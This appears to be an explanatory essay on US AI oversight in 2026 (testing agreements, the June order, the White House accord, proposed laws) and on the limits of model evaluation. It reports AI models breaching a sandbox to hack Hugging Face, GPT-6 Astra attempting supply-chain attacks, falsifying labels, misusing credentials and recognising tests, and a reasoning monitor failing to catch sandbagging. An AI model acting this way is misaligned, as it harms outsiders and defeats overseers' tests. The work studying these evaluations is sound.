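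American politicians considered a federal licence for AI well before the events of 2026. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme run by an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither proposal. The Biden administration instead obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July and eight more in September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists internal and external testing before release among them. In October the White House issued an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to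 report their safety test results to the government. The order did not require a licence, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Federal testing by agreement

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release. These replaced earlier agreements, which the parties had renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

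Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see its underlying capabilities. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. CAISI may also examine a model after release. The announcement mentions no waiting period and no power for CAISI to hold a model back. A developer that disliked the results could still release the model and would lose little except goodwill.

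Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before deployment on a voluntary basis, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the American order of June by lawyers at the firm Skadden. The paper describes the institute's role as more institutionalised than anything in the order.

### The June order

President Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Most of it is about defending government computers. Section 3 covers frontier models and gave the agencies 60 days to build two things.

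The first was a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of sensitive government networks, decides the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". An advantage over a compute threshold is that this level depends on what the model can do, not on how much arithmetic went into it. A disadvantage is that a developer cannot check its model against a secret limit, as a bicycle maker can check a drawing against the UCI's published limits before paying any fee, and under the order has to ask whether the model is covered.

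The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had unremarkable hacking skills would not be a covered frontier model.

The agencies' other task was to work with developers to design a voluntary framework through which a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order counts back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe the period as 30 days before release. These partners are organisations that get the model before the public does, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the government helps to choose them. A covered model could therefore go through two closed stages before its public release, and the order limits the length of only the first.

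Participation is voluntary, and the order contains no penalty for a company that declines. But Levi and colleagues think such a company might do worse in competing for government contracts or lose its chance to become a trusted partner. They advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release plans.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section shall authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This provision applies only to the powers in that section. Agencies keep any authority they have under other laws, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export controls to demand a licence for two Anthropic models. A developer could not have relied on section 3(c) to resist, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

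### The August framework

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public does not know which models it covers or what its thresholds are. Smaller AI companies were unhappy because they might one day have to meet rules that only their larger competitors had seen.

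Keeping the government's cyber tests secret is easy to defend, because developers could train models to do well on published tests and an enemy could learn from them what American agencies fear most. These reasons do not obviously justify secrecy about how long a review lasts, who conducts it or what happens when the government and the company disagree. On 9 September a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models.

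Bicycle makers were able to object to the UCI's first procedure in 2011 because they had the document. Outsiders do not have the August framework, so they cannot object in the same way, and any faults in it are likely to last longer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the president published the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. No court will enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

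The companies accepted four layers of control, which Deutscher (2026) describes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Each company is to have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive fields such as biology and that block cyberattacks. A dedicated team manages these controls, an outside auditor verifies that they work, and an independent board committee oversees the team and reviews the auditor's reports. Deutscher notes that the leading developers already had such controls, and that they sometimes fail. In August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

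That incident explains one of the accord's more specific promises, that the companies will ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The auditors are to judge whether systems work as their designers intended, which is an odd standard for a safety check because it takes the designers' intentions as given. A model designed to be very good at finding weaknesses in software would meet this standard if it worked well.

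The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the government's AI task force added some at a meeting in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee hold a first compliance review. SpaceX replaces xAI on the December list because Elon Musk's companies have combined. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

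The accord does not tie a company's controls to the release of a particular model. A company could keep every promise in it and still release a new model on 30 December that no outsider had examined. The accord may still matter for later law, because it would leave each of the six companies with an auditor and a set of written controls, which a statute could then require the company to show. The accord also mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for AI safety.

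### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on 2 June, the date of the president's order. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated the plan provision by provision. Its main provision would require every frontier model to undergo an evaluation by CAISI before release, Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a finished evaluation.

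These two features reinforce each other. Suppose CAISI had enough staff for two evaluations at a time and three developers submitted models in the same week. The third could wait for the deadline to pass and release its model untested. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. In cycling, if the UCI takes too long over a frame, the rider has to use another one, so the delay hurts the manufacturer. Under OpenAI's plan, a delay could instead expose the public to an untested model. A developer might fairly answer that if the government could delay a release by doing nothing, it could block a model without ever having to justify it.

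Besides the evaluation, the plan would have large developers hire an outside auditor every year and publish reports on how they evaluate severe risks. Government purchasing would depend on whether developers met the requirements. Companies would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that had followed the rules. Khan considers this liability the real source of the plan's force, and complains that OpenAI leaves it as a single principle.

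Her main criticism is that OpenAI's plan could remove California's working law before its federal replacement could do anything. OpenAI would have Congress turn the ideas in the three state laws into a federal law, which it calls "reverse federalism", and then override the states. Congress could override them in a day, but building the evaluations would take years, because there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control over an AI system, or its progress in improving itself. The plan leaves CAISI to develop these methods with the companies it would measure.

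The plan doesn't define several of its terms, including "severe risk", on which the evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability all depend. As a warning, Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, officials had not settled which incidents count. She also doubts the need for a new private industry of assessors, since the country has about five frontier developers and government staff might assess them faster and more independently.

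### Anthropic's framework

Eight days later, Anthropic took the opposite position on blocking. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks Congress to let the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Khan compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft, under which designs that fail their tests are not allowed to fly.

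The framework would cover a model only if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich company that had trained a powerful model but sold nothing. A developer with $400 million in AI revenue and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt, however dangerous its model was. The UCI has no such size threshold, so a workshop that makes ten frames a year must get them approved just as a large brand does.

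The framework covers four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI research by AI systems, which could make the other three worse. Developers would test for these and publish a summary. At least one qualified independent evaluator would then publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Developers would also have to secure their model weights against theft, including by employees and foreign states. Civil penalties would depend on global annual revenue and rise with each repeat violation.

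"Block or deter" covers two rather different systems. Blocking could mean that no covered model is released until an official agrees, which would be pre-release approval, while deterring could mean a very large fine for a company that released a dangerous model, with no consultation required before release. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might start with a lighter version and strengthen it as tests improve. It also asks for safeguards against misuse of the blocking power. The case for those safeguards became somewhat stronger two days after publication, when the Commerce Department's licence demand led Anthropic to withdraw its own models.

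Anthropic would keep state laws in force unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Even then, the federal law would override state laws only on the safety matters it covered. This removes most of the gap that Khan fears in OpenAI's plan, because state protections would stay until comparable federal ones replaced them.

Both companies deserve some credit for asking for rules that would bind them, which is unusual. Both could also bear the cost more easily than a newcomer, as large bicycle makers could with the UCI's first flat fee. Anthropic's size limits protect small developers from this cost until they grow. OpenAI promises to protect small developers too, but Khan finds that it has not yet said where its threshold would lie or who would pay for the evaluations.

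### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June, before the Senate negotiators had produced a text. A discussion draft is meant to gather comments and has no legal standing until a member introduces it as a bill.

In the Senate, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would establish an AI Safety Board and provide for access to models 45 days before the release itself, a longer period than the president's 30 days.

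On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. Senior executives from the AI companies were at the White House for the accord that day. Warner promised to continue, but Congress was about to leave until after the November elections. His defeat shows very little about how many senators would support the bill, because there was no count of votes for and against it.

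Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a different bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Senate aides and others close to the talks described these terms to Reuters, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

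If enacted in that form, it would be the first American statute to give officials direct power over the release of AI models as such. It would go further than OpenAI's blueprint, but its route to court would give developers more protection than they had in June. It would also override state AI laws, which could lose it the support of senators who are content with California's. Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department and therefore CAISI, has stressed catastrophic risks involving biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. The main dispute in the talks was over who would run those tests.

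## Who does the testing and what the tests can show

The senators drafting a power to block unsafe AI models have not agreed on who should test them. In cycling, the UCI checks the shape of a frame but relies on the maker's ISO certificate for its strength. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs motor sport, is stricter about safety products. The FIA's (2024) regulations for circuit equipment, such as crash barriers, require the manufacturer first to send a model of the product to a test house that the FIA has approved. The test house runs the tests in the FIA's standard for that product and writes a report, which must be no more than a year old when the FIA receives the application. The FIA then checks the design and performance against its standard. An approval lasts five years, during which the FIA can audit the manufacturer's quality control at a week's notice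 or less.

In motor sport, someone other than the manufacturer runs the test that decides whether a barrier is approved. AI developers do most of the testing of their own models and usually decide themselves whether the results are good enough for release.

### Four possible testers

| Tester | Access | Expertise | Capacity | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, from training onwards | Knows its own model best | The largest | Earns money from the release |
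| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | By agreement, often with safeguards off | Broad, with some methods still missing | Limited by public staffing | Sells nothing, but needs developers' cooperation |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to | Strong in particular fields | Small teams, sometimes with only days to test | Social ties to developers and a need for continued access |
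| Classified government testers | By agreement, for up to 30 days | Secret knowledge of threats | Not public; needs staff with clearances | May want to use the abilities they find |

A developer can test on a scale that outsiders rarely match. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulation of 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI recorded 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages.

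The developer also chooses which results to advertise. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. As Gooding points out, the announcement omitted less flattering findings by outside testers. OpenAI did include them in the system card, the technical document that developers publish with a new model, but far fewer people read system cards.

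The two government institutes have no product to sell. The British one, AISI, lists tests of hacking, sabotage in AI safety research and whether chatbots admit to being machines among its 2026 work. It also worked with CAISI, its American counterpart, to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading closed American models at hacking. AISI tested Astra with access to the model's unedited written reasoning and with its cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, turned off. AISI depends on developers for such access, and a developer that disliked its findings could offer less next time. Khan says the US government lacks the model access, methods and specialist staff needed for a frontier evaluation, though it could acquire them.

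Testers with access to classified intelligence about what hostile states are trying to do may recognise a dangerous ability that others would overlook. But Khan warns that using this intelligence to test models would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form. An agency that breaks into foreign computers may also have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, and nobody outside government can check the agency's test results.

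Independent evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research tests for deception and Irregular for hacking, while METR, a nonprofit, studies what models can do working on their own. Their main difficulty has been a lack of time. In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quoted an expert who said evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get five days. Apollo had three days with Astra. By comparison, the UCI allows itself up to three months for a bicycle frame.

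### Evaluators inside the company

In the second half of 2026, two developers arranged for evaluators to work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

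Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

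OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study the inner workings of models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Findings delayed past a model's launch could no longer affect the decision to release it.

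By then, METR had published its first results from inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

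The public cannot see most of the reasons for that conclusion. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the redaction categories it announced in October.

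Reports can be published with less redaction than this. METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But outsiders cannot check METR's estimate as they could check a bicycle frame, which anyone can measure even though the maker keeps its drawings secret.

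Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. As evidence of this closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw.

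METR has since shown that it will contradict Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This partly answers the objection that METR is too close to Anthropic, but not the objection that it lacks authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the regulator that employs them can penalise the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings and needs Anthropic's permission to stay on site.

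Access also does little good without a sound test. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face may soon become an evaluator itself, since Anthropic has had early discussions with it about the role.

### Measuring a tube and estimating a risk

Different inspectors should get the same width when they measure a frame tube, even weeks apart, but a model can respond differently each time it receives the same request. A tester therefore has to run the model many times, count how often a harmful behaviour occurs and infer how often it would occur in use.

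The hardest result to interpret is a clean one. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial. It then gets through one trial without misbehaving with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually ask which *p* would produce one only 5 per cent of the time:

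(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful acts per million similar uses at that rate |
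|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A rate of 0.3 per cent might be acceptable in a product that a few hundred people use. But suppose users give a model 10 million tasks a day, and one in a thousand of these resembles the situation in the test. The model would then face 10,000 such situations a day and would misbehave in 30 of them. The developer could have run 1,000 trials before release without seeing any misbehaviour.

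Apollo's tests of Astra show how easily a tester can miss rare behaviour. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, according to Gooding. At that rate, a tester would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification in 100 runs, and an 18 per cent chance of seeing none in 1,000. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so Apollo needed far fewer runs to detect the behaviour.

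Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the instructions explained the harm false labels could do, and Astra falsified no labels. By the rule of three, the rate under those instructions is probably below 0.015 per cent. The result does not extend to other kinds of dishonesty, or even to the same task with different instructions.

The rule also requires independent trials. Testers often run each scenario several times, and a model that misbehaves once in a scenario is likely to do so again. Running 100 scenarios five times each therefore provides less information than running 500 different scenarios once each, and the true upper limit is higher than 3/*n*.

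Tests of what a model can do have a similar weakness, because success proves that the model can do a task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both Astra models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left any way in. In Irregular's tests, Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Yet in OpenAI's assessment, which let the model use up to 64 sub-agents, it wrote a working exploit for the hardened core of an operating system within 12 hours.

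The amount of computing allowed in a test can also change its result, as AISI found when it raised the limits for AI agents. Unlike a certificate for a frame's width, a certificate for a model's abilities would have to specify the tools, time and computing that the tester gave the model.

### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a government evaluation of a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra. It tested whether the model, when given a hacking exercise, would attack outsiders who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI ran the tests before the model's public release, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

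The question arose from real incidents, including one during an earlier AISI exercise. The institute gave AI agents live internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the cyber classifiers. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorized actions while looking for a way into the target. A tester of AI models can cause the harm it is trying to prevent, a risk the UCI does not face when it measures an illegal frame.

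AISI simulated everything in the new tests. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios written by a model, each run five times with a limit of 200 turns. In the main tests, Astra began with a summary of many hours of failed attempts at the exercise. A second model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the computers and people that Astra tried to contact. The instructions specified which networks Astra could attack, and these did not include the public internet. The cyber classifiers were again off.

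In a typical bad run, Astra found that the target used open-source software, which volunteers maintain and anyone can inspect. It tried to reach the target by inserting malicious code into that software, a method called a supply-chain attack. It wrote the code, opened an account under an invented identity and submitted the code to the maintainers, sometimes after sending harmless contributions to win their trust. In some runs it used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

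*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. The older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues regard these as minimum figures, since many runs ended while the model was still trying to create an account.

The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke attacks on strangers, and the public version of Astra has classifiers that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. The figures therefore do not show how often Astra attacks strangers in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, because the researchers tested them with the same kind of temptation and without those safeguards.

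Even so, AISI's comparison conflicts with OpenAI's. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, but in AISI's simulations Astra left that scope more than four times as often as Sol. Both organisations may have measured correctly, because they put the models in different situations, whereas two bicycle inspectors who measured correctly would agree on which of two tubes is wider.

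AISI's own results also varied with the wording of the instructions. On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. In an earlier version of the evaluation, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not address internet use and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it.

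Asking for permission also did not reliably stop Astra. On the same ten scenarios, it asked the user to approve a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, which the earlier models never did. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated that as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written the reply.

### Models that recognise a test

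More trials help only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that did not. US approval tests measured a car's emissions on laboratory rollers as it ran through a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

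More laboratory tests would have given the same passing result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their findings in 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit the deception until 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 the European Union added a road test to its approval procedure.

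AI models also show signs of recognising tests. According to Gooding, Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo said that, given this awareness and the three days it had for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The same caution applies to the clean record in 20,000 runs, however small the statistical upper limit.

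Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect tests, and an expert with access to the software could find it. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find that ability by reading its weights. Testers often look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, but this may soon stop working. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases on one benchmark and none on another. OpenAI wrote that if the model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

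Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes justified its attacks in AISI's simulations by saying that the targets were not real, so the figure for real targets might be lower than 29.2 per cent. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks and part of the increase over Sol.

They still consider the behaviour dangerous, partly because Astra was often unsure. In some runs it attacked a target that it had earlier described as probably real. It also misjudged what was fake, once dismissing a file's digital fingerprint as synthetic for having 63 characters when it had the correct 64. Gooding notes that other models have wrongly declared real systems to be simulations before attacking them. A model that attacks whatever it believes is simulated could therefore attack a real system by mistake.

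AISI faces a trade-off between realism and safety that vehicle testers did not. Testing Volkswagen's cars on the road was more realistic and added little risk. Giving an AI agent access to the real internet also makes a test more realistic, but AISI had already seen that this could put outsiders at risk. A full simulation protects outsiders but gives the model more clues that it is in a test. AISI tried to reduce these clues by giving the second model tools to produce accurate file fingerprints, for example, and by having it go back and correct its mistakes.

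### What an imperfect test still catches

A test that misses rare failures can still find common ones, which users would otherwise meet first. If a model misbehaves in 29.2 per cent of runs, the chance that ten independent runs will all be clean is only about 3 per cent. A thousand runs would almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs.

Not every product is designed to cheat. When the West Virginia researchers drove three diesel cars on the road, two Volkswagens far exceeded the emission limits, but a BMW mostly met them, so the laboratory result was correct for that car. If regulators had abandoned the laboratory test in 2015, manufacturers would have had no reason to fit emission controls.

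Souly and colleagues acknowledge that AISI's evaluation covered only one kind of misbehaviour in a limited set of scenarios, and they think it very unlikely that they found every related problem. But the evaluation revealed a tendency that OpenAI's announcement had not mentioned, and it gave users an easy precaution, which is to state explicitly that anything not listed is out of bounds. It also gave developers a reason to keep working on barriers that do not depend on the model behaving well.

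A bad result is more informative than a good one, so tests of this kind are better grounds for refusing approval than for granting it. If a model attacked strangers in a quarter of its runs, an authority could reasonably hold it back until the developer showed that its safeguards stopped the attacks. If the tests found no attacks, the authority could certify only that result, for a stated number of runs under stated conditions. A buyer might read that as a promise of safety, as some cyclists probably did with the UCI's early labels.

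The comparison with cycling is least helpful when a developer whose model failed wants to repeat the test. The UCI can publish its boxes because a frame designed to fit them complies. If AISI published all its scenarios, a developer could train a model to behave well in those and learn little about its behaviour elsewhere. AISI's paper includes the opening material for five of them, enough to show other researchers how the test works while keeping most of the scenarios out of training data.

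## What an approval covers when the product changes

A test result applies only to the product tested. If a mechanic files away part of the fork after the UCI has approved a frameset, or a developer connects a model to the internet after an institute has tested it offline, the approval no longer covers the product in use. Cycling deals with this mainly by forbidding changes. Car regulators allow changes but keep checking the factory. AI developers and their customers alter models far more often than either industry alters its products.

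### Filed forks, added tape and race checks

In the edition of its guide labelled for September 2027, the UCI requires riders to use equipment as the manufacturer supplied it, "without any modification whatsoever". A rider who modifies it is solely liable for the result and may face disciplinary action. The UCI's 2023 guide already banned shortening a saddle, adapting approved wheels and taping handlebars to meet a limit on their proportions. A UCI race notice to teams also bans cutting off part of the shifters.

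Fork lugs show why the rule covers such small changes. They are raised edges at the fork ends that help hold the front wheel in if its fastening comes loose, and mechanics filed them off to change wheels faster. This hardly alters the frame's outline, so the fork would still fit the UCI's boxes, but it violates the international safety standard. The UCI announced that it would check specifically for filed lugs from the 2013 season.

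Even this ban has exceptions. Riders may wrap handlebars for grip and tape over the valve hole of a disc wheel or the access holes for bolts. But they may not use tape that sticks out or enlarges the general shape of the equipment, or fit a carbon cover to a chainring.

Under the 2027 edition, officials can check equipment before, during or after a race. They can seize an item even if the rider never used it in competition, and the UCI can keep a non-compliant item until disciplinary proceedings end. A rider who refuses a check faces a suspension of one month to a year, a fine of CHF 1,000 to 100,000, or both. A team faces a suspension of up to six months and the same maximum fine. Without a penalty for refusing, a team with an illegal bicycle would do better to hide it than to hand it over.

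### Checking the factory as well as the design

Carmakers face a stronger control called conformity of production, in which the authority keeps comparing what the factory makes with the approved type. The consolidated vehicle regulation (European Union, 2024) requires the authority to check or test samples taken at the manufacturer's premises at least once every three years, unless a more specific rule sets another interval. Where a test allows a range of values, the authority picks the values at random so that the manufacturer cannot prepare for one known setting. The authority also has access to the vehicle's software and algorithms. If production no longer matches the approved type, the authority must either have it corrected or withdraw the approval.

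The authority may also audit a factory's controls at any time under an annex to the same European Union regulation. According to the German car industry association VDA, member states must spot-check approved vehicles already on the market and publish the results.

Manufacturers can still change an approved car. They must report any change to the recorded details without delay, however small, and the authority decides how to treat it. If the car still complies and no test needs repeating, the authority issues a "revision", which updates the paperwork. If the change calls for further tests or alters the certificate, the authority issues a numbered "extension". If an extension cannot cover the change, the manufacturer must apply for a new approval.

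Checking that each copy matches the approved version is less necessary for AI models, because copies of a weights file are identical, whereas two cars from the same line may differ if a machine has worn or a supplier has changed. An inspector of a hosted model would instead need to know whether the developer was still running the approved file with the same settings.

### What is the "type" of an AI model?

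A car's type is a set of recorded particulars. A comparable record for an AI model would have to cover at least six layers.

| Layer | Who can change it | How often | How a change could alter the tested risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, if it hosts the model | Every few weeks or months | New abilities or new tendencies |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, and customers it allows | Whenever a customer wants | New skills, or fewer refusals |
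| System instructions | The developer and its customers | Daily, if they wish | Wider or narrower limits on behaviour |
| Safeguards | The developer, and sometimes customers | Within hours in an emergency | Dangerous answers become easier or harder to get |
| Connected tools | The developer, customers and users | From one task to the next | The model can act on outside systems |
| Number of agents | Whoever runs the task, or the model itself | During a task | More attempts, and errors that spread |

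Even the weights, which seem the obvious thing to approve, can change after approval. A developer may train a model further under the same name, or make it cheaper to run by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that such techniques make it hard to separate one model from the next. The Commission therefore treats all the developer's work on a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model.

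Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that it drafts new ones better, but the extra training can also weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, even if nobody intended it.

System instructions are text that a developer or customer places ahead of the user's request. They are very easy to change, and a change can greatly affect how the model behaves. In the British institute's simulations, one extra sentence about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. An approval based on tests with that sentence would provide little evidence of how the model behaves without it.

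The institute avoided a similar problem with safeguards by switching off Astra's cyber classifiers. A tester who finds a model acceptable with a safeguard off doesn't need to retest it each time the developer adjusts the safeguard. If the model is acceptable only with the safeguard on, the approval must also cover the safeguard. European car law has a precedent for this. When a component works only together with other parts, the authority restricts its approval accordingly and states the conditions for fitting the component.

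A model that can describe how to break into a server can also attempt it once it has a web connection and a command line. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, sorts changes by layer so that regulators can write guidance on each. It groups tools with new data sources, revised instructions and the software that lets a model work through many steps by itself.

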